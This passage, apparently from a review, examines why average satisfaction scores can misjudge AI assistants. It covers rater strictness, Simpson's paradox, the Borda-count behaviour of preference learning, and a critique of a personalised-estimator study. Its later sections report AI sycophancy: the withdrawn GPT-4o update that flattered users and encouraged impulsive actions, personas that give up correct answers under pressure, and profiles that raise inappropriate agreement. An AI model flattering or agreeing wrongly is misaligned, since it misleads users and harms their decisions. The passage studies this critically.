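GPT-4.1-mini writes the reasoning from part of a conversation and the seeker's score. The reasoning covers what the seeker wanted, which strategy the supporter used, whether the two matched, and why the seeker gave that score. Llama 3 8B then learns to write such reasoning and predict the score from the conversation alone. In one case, a seeker explained that drinking had disturbed their sleep, the supporter asked whether they had lost their job because of it, and the seeker gave a 2. GPT-4.1-mini attributed the 2 to the supporter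 ignoring the seeker's feelings by asking about the job.

The seeker never gave a reason, so this explanation is a guess made to fit a known score. GPT-4.1-mini also named the supporter's strategy correctly in only 63% of the training examples. Fu and colleagues call the reasoning personalised, but the model receives only the conversation, the type of problem and the seeker's emotion. Without ratings from the seeker's other conversations, its estimate can't account for whether this person is usually strict.

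The clustering step uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ words, where the model gives word $w_t$ the probability $P(w_t)$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(w_t)\Big)$$

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A model trained on similar conversations should have a lower perplexity.

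Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a method for finding groups whose members are not known in advance. It alternates between assigning people to groups using the current description of each group and updating those descriptions to fit the new assignments. Suppose that four users' average scores are 2.0, 2.4, 4.2 and 4.6, and the starting guess is that one group averages 4 and the other 5. The first three users are closer to 4, so the groups' averages become 2.87 and 4.6. The user with 4.2 is then closer to the second group and moves there. The averages become 2.2 and 4.4, and nobody moves again. Standard EM gives each user a probability of belonging to each group, while this simpler version, like the one that Fu and colleagues use, assigns each user to a single group. The split in this example separates either strict users from lenient ones or users with bad conversations from users with good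 ones, and it gives no information about their preferences.

Fu and colleagues apply EM to two copies of their language model. They start with the minority conversations and an equal number of majority ones, and divide each set at random into 20 batches. In every round, each batch goes to whichever model has the lower perplexity on it, and each model then trains on the batches it received. In the best run, the minority model had 17 batches after two rounds and the majority model had 23. Because the batches are random mixtures and move as a whole, the procedure can't sort individual users by preference within either starting group, although Fu and colleagues describe the result as clusters of users with similar preferences.

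The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model predicts scores and receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A common algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the model in small steps. A penalty also keeps the model close to a reference model:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = r_t - 0.2 \times \text{KL}_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at word $t$, which is zero until the end, and $\text{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's probabilities for that word differ from the reference model's. Ordinary PPO uses one reference model for everyone. The group-aware version uses the minority or majority model, whichever has the lower perplexity. This should stop training from pulling every prediction towards what the majority would say.

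### Small gains on the test set

The table shows the macro F1 on the test set, which is the average of the F1 scores for low and high ratings.

| Starting model | Before PPO | Plain PPO | Group-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on scores | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Trained on scores, with a prompt that asks for reasoning | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Trained on scores and written reasoning | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

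Group-aware PPO raised macro F1 by 0.04 and 0.05 for the two weaker starting models, but plain PPO did better for the strongest one. Fu and colleagues think errors in GPT-4.1-mini's reasoning conflicted with the choice of group. The differences may also be due to chance, because the researchers used one random seed and a small test set. Its 130 conversations probably contain about 140 low scores, so the share of these that a model finds has a standard error of about four percentage points.

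The method was also not especially good at finding dissatisfied users. Its best F1 for low scores was 0.36, while GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.40 with a simple prompt and no training. Labeling every score low would give an F1 of about 0.31.

### What "minority" means in these data

A conversation can fall into the minority because the seeker was strict, the supporter did a poor job, or the seeker wanted a different kind of support. Only the last reason is a difference in preference. To show that seekers' preferences differ, Fu and colleagues divided supporters' strategies into emotion-oriented ones, such as reassurance, and cognition-oriented ones, such as questions and suggestions.

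| Group | High scores, cognition-oriented | High scores, emotion-oriented | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 91% | 94% | 1.5 |
| Minority | 33% | 44% | 1.6 |

Both groups gave high scores more often to emotion-oriented strategies. Fu and colleagues consider the preference stronger in the minority, where the gap is 11 percentage points, compared with 3 in the majority. But the majority had little room for a larger gap, because it already gave high scores to 91% of cognition-oriented messages. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a high score for emotion-oriented messages by the odds for cognition-oriented ones, is less affected by this ceiling and is nearly the same in both groups. The groups clearly differ in the overall level of their scores, but the 60% rule guarantees that difference.

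Some conversations fall into the minority group by chance. Across both groups, about 81.5% of scores in the table's data are high. If every score had that same chance of being high, about 8% of conversations with six scores would still have 60% or fewer high scores.

Fu and colleagues also treat each conversation as a separate user, so the same person could be in the majority for one conversation and in the minority for another. In the original collection, Liu and colleagues counted 532 seekers in 1,053 conversations, or about two conversations each. Fu and colleagues used a version with 1,300 conversations.

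Researchers could use these repeated conversations to separate the causes. Strictness would be a likely explanation if the same seekers gave low scores to different supporters, while poor support would be more likely if particular supporters received low scores from different seekers. The filtering of the collection offers weak evidence of strictness. A conversation normally had to leave the seeker less distressed to be included, so at least some of the people who gave low scores had apparently been helped.

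### Whether the true scores influenced the groups

On the validation set, clustering produced much larger gains than the full method achieved on the test set.

| Starting model | Macro F1 before clustering | Macro F1 after clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on scores | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| With a prompt that asks for reasoning | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| With written reasoning | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Fu and colleagues report each model's best round of EM, chosen on the same data used to evaluate it. This makes the results look slightly too good, but the other rounds of the run that scored 0.76 still reached 0.71 to 0.74, so choosing the best round can't explain most of the gain.

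More seriously, the true scores may have helped decide which group each conversation went to. The published formula averages over all the words in a user's dialogue data. Each training example ends with the score, and Fu and colleagues do not say they leave it out. In the version with written reasoning, the example also contains an explanation that GPT-4.1-mini wrote after seeing the score.

A single score can determine which model has the lower perplexity, because only differences between the two models' predictions affect the comparison. Suppose both models predict every word of a conversation equally well, but the minority model gives the seeker's actual score of 2 a probability of 40% and the majority model gives it 5%. The minority model then has the lower perplexity, however long the conversation is. Because the score was low, the method would send the conversation to a model that tends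 to predict low scores.

An estimator could produce results like these by knowing only the user's group. If it ignored the content of the messages and predicted a low score for every message in a minority conversation and a high score for every message in a majority one, its macro F1 would be 0.78, based on the counts that Fu and colleagues publish for the whole collection. That is slightly above their best validation result. The clustered models behaved much like this estimator. Within the majority, their F1 for low scores was between 0 and 0.19, so they rarely identified a dissatisfied moment in an otherwise good conversation.

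This evidence doesn't prove that the true scores leaked into the assignment, because the models may have recognised unhappy seekers from what the seekers wrote. The smaller gains on the test set don't settle the question, because they come from the final model after reinforcement learning, and Fu and colleagues give no test results for clustering alone. Rerunning their published code with the scores and the written reasoning removed from the perplexity calculation would show how much of the gain remains. Until someone does that, the test results are the better guide to what the method can do.

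### Small groups

Fu and colleagues also divided each group in the validation data into up to 20 subgroups. They count 766 "users" in these subgroups, but the validation set has only about 130 conversations, so each "user" is evidently a single rated message. With written reasoning, the minority subgroups had between 2 and 22 members, and their weighted F1, which gives the more common class more influence, ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. Changing one prediction in a subgroup of four can change its score substantially. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method predicts some minority subgroups poorly, but these data are too limited to identify those subgroups reliably.

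Demographic groups also have too little data when they are defined narrowly. DICES has fewer than ten raters on average for each combination of age group and ethnicity, and Occhipinti and colleagues limited each profile to two characteristics because narrower groups had too few annotators. Smaller groups may describe their members better, but using them loses the main advantage of grouping, which is having more data.

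Petrova and colleagues deal with this by estimating all the groups together. For a participant with a given age, ethnicity and political affiliation, the strength of a model is

$$\theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_{\text{age}} + u_{\text{ethnicity}} + u_{\text{politics}})$$

where $\theta$ is its overall strength and each $u$ is an adjustment for one characteristic. The method shrinks the adjustments, as the Bayesian methods did for individual severity, so a group with few members borrows information from everyone else. The drawback is that the adjustments simply add up, so the model can't represent a preference that exists only among, say, older Black participants.

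The same approach could combine group and individual estimates by shrinking each user's estimate towards their group's average instead of the overall average. If the group's average is 3.7 and the overall average is 4, this lowers the first prediction for a new user by 0.3 points. With the earlier weight of $n/(n+4)$ on the user's own scores, the difference falls to 0.13 points after five ratings and 0.03 after 36.

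## Why one satisfaction score can misjudge an assistant

If assistant X has a higher average satisfaction score than assistant Y, a company will usually conclude that X is better. That conclusion depends on four assumptions: a score means the same thing whoever gives it, both assistants have the same mix of raters, the average treats people with different needs fairly, and people are more satisfied when an assistant serves them better. Careful sampling can give both assistants the same mix of raters, but it can't show that satisfied users were well served.

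### Whether a 4 means the same from everyone

A comparison between two assistants, X and Y, can still be fair when some raters are harsher than others. If Ben takes a point off every score, he lowers his scores for X and Y equally. The gap between the assistants' average scores stays the same as long as raters like him make up the same share of each assistant's raters.

Differences in how users use the scale are harder to cancel out. Suppose one user gives X a 4 and Y a 5, while another gives X a 5 and Y a 1. X averages 4.5 and Y averages 3. This is fair if the second user felt four times as strongly. But if both felt equally strongly and the first never gives less than a 4, the second user has four times the influence for no good reason.

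An average also treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose assistant X gets equal numbers of 2s and 5s and assistant Y gets only 3s, so X leads by 3.5 to 3. If scores of 1 to 5 really stand for satisfaction levels of 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, Y leads by 4 to 3.5. An analyst can sometimes rule out such a reversal by comparing the assistants' shares of ratings that are at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. If one assistant is ahead or level on all four, it can't fall behind under any other spacing of the steps, provided that all raters share the same spacing.

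### How the mix of raters can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, both lenient and strict users prefer Y.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average from lenient users | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Average from strict users | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Lenient users' share of raters | 80% | 30% |
| Overall average | 4.26 | 3.86 |

Assistant Y scores 0.2 points higher than assistant X with each kind of user but 0.4 points lower overall, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Lenient users give scores 1.2 points higher than strict ones, and their share is 50 percentage points larger among X's raters. This difference in mix raises X's average by 0.6 points relative to Y's, and subtracting Y's 0.2-point advantage leaves X 0.4 points ahead. In this example, the ranking reverses whenever X's share of lenient raters exceeds Y's by more than about 17 percentage points (0.2 divided by 1.2).

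To correct for this, the company can apply the same mix of users to both assistants. With equal numbers of lenient and strict users, X averages 3.9 and Y averages 4.1. This only works if the company can identify lenient users without using the ratings it is trying to correct. If it called everyone who gave Y a low score strict, it would mistake Y's failures for strictness in the users. It can avoid this by grouping users based on something recorded before they used either assistant, such as their ratings of reference conversations.

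Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, that assistants differ in personality and so attract different people. A single assistant's mix of users can also change over time. The researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions that could distort a user's beliefs or decisions seemed to become more common, but they could not tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in what people used it for, or in who gave feedback. A company whose average satisfaction score drifts over a year has the same difficulty identifying the cause.

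### What an average leaves out

An assistant whose ratings are half 3s and half 4s averages 3.5, and so does one whose ratings are half 2s and half 5s. The first is reliably mediocre, while the second is excellent half the time and poor the rest. Someone looking for film suggestions might prefer the second, because a bad suggestion does little harm, while someone booking trains might prefer the first.

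The share of dissatisfied turns doesn't always show the difference. Wang and colleagues count scores of 3 or lower as dissatisfied, which gives both assistants a rate of 50%. Bodigutla and colleagues count only scores below 3, which gives rates of 0% and 50%. A company should therefore report the full distribution of scores, or at least the rates for both cut-offs.

Even the full distribution doesn't show who was dissatisfied. Every user could have some good conversations and some bad ones, giving a mix of 5s and 2s that averages 3.5, or half the users could always give a 5 and the other half always a 2. In the second case, the users who always give a 2 may need a different assistant. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to group the scores by user.

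The average also depends on whether it weights ratings or users equally. If one enthusiast rates 90 turns at an average of 4.5, and nine other people rate 10 turns each at an average of 3.5, the average is 4.0 when each rating counts equally but 3.6 when each user does.

### What preference learning does with hidden differences

The way a company combines different people's judgments also affects how it trains its assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score each response. Training then makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The usual reward model is based on the Bradley–Terry formula and has no information about who made each choice.

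Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or income. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a, b)$$

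Here $A$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices in which people prefer $a$ to $b$. A response's Borda count is its average win rate, which depends on how many people prefer it, not how much they care. Suppose a quarter of users have a tight budget and need prices in a travel plan, while the rest prefer a shorter plan.

| Response | Score from 75% of users | Score from the other 25% | Average score | Choices won |
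|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with prices | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 25% |
| Shorter plan without prices | 5 | 1 | 4.00 | 75% |

An estimator fitted to the ratings by least-squares regression predicts the average score and ranks the plan with prices first. A reward model trained on choices ranks the shorter plan first, although a quarter of users would give it a 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training leads the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms students who need the grant.

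The Borda count can also differ from majority rule. Suppose that 60% of users prefer response P to Q and Q to R, while the other 40% prefer Q to R and R to P. P wins 60% of choices against each of the others, while Q wins 40% against P and 100% against R. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, Q has a Borda count of 0.63 and P has 0.57, so preference learning ranks Q first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting methods in machine learning, lists this as a known failure of the Borda count.

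Q may still be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. A more serious problem is that Q wins only because R is included, even though everyone prefers Q to R. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If P's supporters claimed to prefer R to Q, Q's count would fall to 0.43 and P would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile across raters, measured within each rater's own distribution of values. Like CDF calibration, this puts everyone on a common scale, so a person who gives only 4s and 5s has as much influence as one who uses the whole scale. However, a mild preference can then count as much as a strong one. Averaging the ratings themselves keeps the strength of people's preferences but mixes it with their scoring habits.

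Preference learning normally gives the same ranking as average value when hidden differences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method using only anonymous choices can recover that ranking in every case.

Their own method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of values for each response instead of a single number. In one version, each response has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

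$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers then calculate $r^2$, the share of all variation in value that comes from differences between the responses' means. They tested this on a dataset in which people chose the more helpful response in one half and the less harmful response in the other. Trained on one half at a time, the model had an $r^2$ of 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. Trained on both without being told which was which, it had an $r^2$ of 0.53.

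A low $r^2$ can therefore be a sign that a company's feedback mixes different standards. But chance variation in people's choices also lowers $r^2$, so the company can't tell from it whether users want different things or are just inconsistent.

### When people rate poor help highly

Research on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't, provides the clearest evidence that satisfied users may be poorly served. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

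Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares how different users respond to different versions of a product. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure, so the company was training and testing the model partly on the same kind of signal. Such a test is unlikely to detect that a model has learned to please people in the wrong way. However, OpenAI published no figures from the test and had made several changes at once, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

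To isolate the effect of sycophancy, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a response that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI for eight turns. The table shows how much sycophancy changed their answers on seven-point scales.

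| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the response | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Even the smallest effect on quality, 0.46 points, would be about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. That is more than Y's 0.2-point lead in the earlier example, so a sycophantic assistant could score higher on satisfaction than a better one.

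The results for imagined disputes are better evidence of harm than those for real conflicts, because outside judges had found the person in the imagined disputes at fault. No outsider judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. The comparison also included only support and disapproval, with no neutral response, so participants may have disliked the criticism as much as they liked the flattery.

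In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

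This difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. The sycophantic AI also had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others. Still, a rating at the end of each conversation could not have revealed any effect on users' relationships with friends and family.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels. More than half (54.6%) most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This group was more likely than the others to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

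*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compares satisfaction with accuracy for four GPT-5.4-mini personas. One was told to be objective, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no special instructions. Naveed and Fain measured each persona's accuracy on factual questions after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

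| Persona | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective persona |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The objective persona was the most accurate but had the lowest satisfaction. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the other three, although their accuracy ranged from 8.7% to 59.6%. A company choosing by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate persona and had little basis for choosing among the rest.

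Participants discussed opinions and never saw the factual test, so they did not knowingly reward false answers. They may have disliked the objective persona's tone rather than its disagreement, but Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately and found that agreement significantly changed how people rated the quality of a response, while a warm, human-like style did not.

Real users show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues found that interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions had higher thumbs-up rates than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". However, users who hand over a decision may be pleased for reasons unrelated to the risk. Serious cases were also rare, and the most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one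 in a thousand conversations.

Other evidence suggests that people don't favour agreement indiscriminately. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far responses in three human-preference datasets agreed with the user. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. People often favoured agreement when the user was right, and a good assistant should agree in such cases.

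The collections differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge responses to their own requests, so they are more like users rating an assistant. But the two collections also contain different conversations, so the voters' role may not explain the difference.

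### Whether a personal estimator makes this worse

Correcting an estimator only for a rater's severity adds no reward for flattery, because subtracting a point from every prediction for Ben doesn't change how the responses rank. Learning Ben's preferences is riskier, because if he gives higher scores to responses that agree with him, an accurate estimator will predict higher scores for them. This is harmless when the company only wants to measure Ben's satisfaction, but not when it uses the predictions to train an assistant or choose its responses.

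A shared estimator can learn that people like agreement, because users often state their opinions in the conversation. A personal estimator can also use opinions recorded in earlier conversations, but it may learn that a particular user values criticism. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, 45.4% of people preferred the neutral or challenging AI. A shared estimator that followed the majority would push these people's assistants towards flattery too.

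None of these studies tested a personal satisfaction estimator, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar kind of personalization in assistants. They tested 14 language models with 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, while someone else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were invented and the messages were deliberately tempting, so these figures don't show how often assistants agree inappropriately in practice.

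*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links profiles built from past conversations to more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model wrote poor profiles. It attributes much of this sycophancy to models that personalise by mirroring the user's views. An assistant can also adapt without mirroring, for example by remembering a user's budget and still telling them that their plan exceeds it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, includes questions that check whether an assistant endorses a user's mistaken facts, exaggerated values or false memories of earlier conversations.

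Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of using a judge's rubric as a training signal. They had a language model write rubrics for desirable qualities without mentioning sycophancy. The one for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". For each of 20 qualities, they trained one copy of a small model to satisfy a rubric that emphasised the quality and another to satisfy a rubric that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained for the qualities and 36.9% in those trained for the opposites.

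The difference was modest, even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it. Randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions. A personal rubric recording that Ana likes supportive responses could create the same incentive, so a company should check what the rubric rewards before training on it.

### The case for a single score

Randomly assigning people to X or Y removes the problem in that example, because both groups will then have similar shares of lenient and strict users. With the invented variance of 1.25 used earlier, about 490 ratings per assistant would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Large products can collect that many ratings even if few people rate.

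Uneven steps on the scale may also matter little in a randomised comparison. Cheng and colleagues repeated their analysis with a statistical model that doesn't assume equal steps and reached essentially the same conclusions.

A product team also has to decide whether to release an update. If it has many measures and no agreed priority among them, it can emphasise whichever one favours the version it already prefers. Choosing a single score in advance limits this. User ratings also contain useful information. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

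Random assignment controls who receives each assistant, but not who rates it. Suppose each group is half lenient and half strict users, and both kinds are equally likely to rate X. If lenient users are only half as likely as strict ones to rate Y, they make up a third of Y's raters. Both assistants then average 3.9, and Y's advantage disappears. The team should therefore compare response rates as well as scores. Even if everyone rated, the scores would still measure how pleased people are rather than whether the help was good.

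### What to report beside the average

When the same people rate both assistants, differences in how harshly they rate cancel out. With the earlier variances, detecting a 0.2-point difference takes about 390 people if each rates one conversation with X and one with Y, compared with 980 if each uses only one assistant. Half of the people who use both should start with X and half with Y, because a good first experience may raise expectations for the second.

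These comparisons can also show whether an improvement is widespread, provided each person has several conversations with each assistant. An average gain of 0.2 points might mean that everyone gained 0.2, or that 60% of users gained a point and 40% lost one. One conversation with each assistant isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because even if Y were 0.2 points better for everybody, the earlier variances imply that about 44% of people would rate their conversation with Y lower.

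An assistant's average satisfaction score and its share of dissatisfied turns can rank it differently against other assistants. Wang and colleagues report both in their benchmark because assistants with similar averages can differ noticeably in how often they fail their users. A stricter group of users will produce a higher dissatisfaction rate for the same responses, so comparing assistants by this rate requires the same mix of raters for each, as comparing averages does.

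**Results for groups.** In the college-admissions example, separate averages for low-income and high-income students would show harm that can't be seen in the overall average. A company should choose the groups before looking at the results and report how many people are in each. If it compares two equally good assistants in 20 independent groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5% level.

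Correctness and task success can be checked without relying on the user's rating. For Ana's Porto trip, someone can check whether the train exists and the budget adds up. Companies can also test for flattery directly. Naveed and Fain used a test that asks for feedback on a piece of work, then asks again after adding that the user really likes it. When the two sets of feedback differed in tone, the second was more positive 94.7% of the time for the baseline persona and 65.2% of the time for the objective persona. Companies can also ask users to rate the advice again after acting on it.

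A weighted total of all these would let high satisfaction make up for wrong train times. A company can avoid this by setting a minimum standard for correctness and using satisfaction to choose among the versions that meet it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind, committing to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even if the A/B test looks good.
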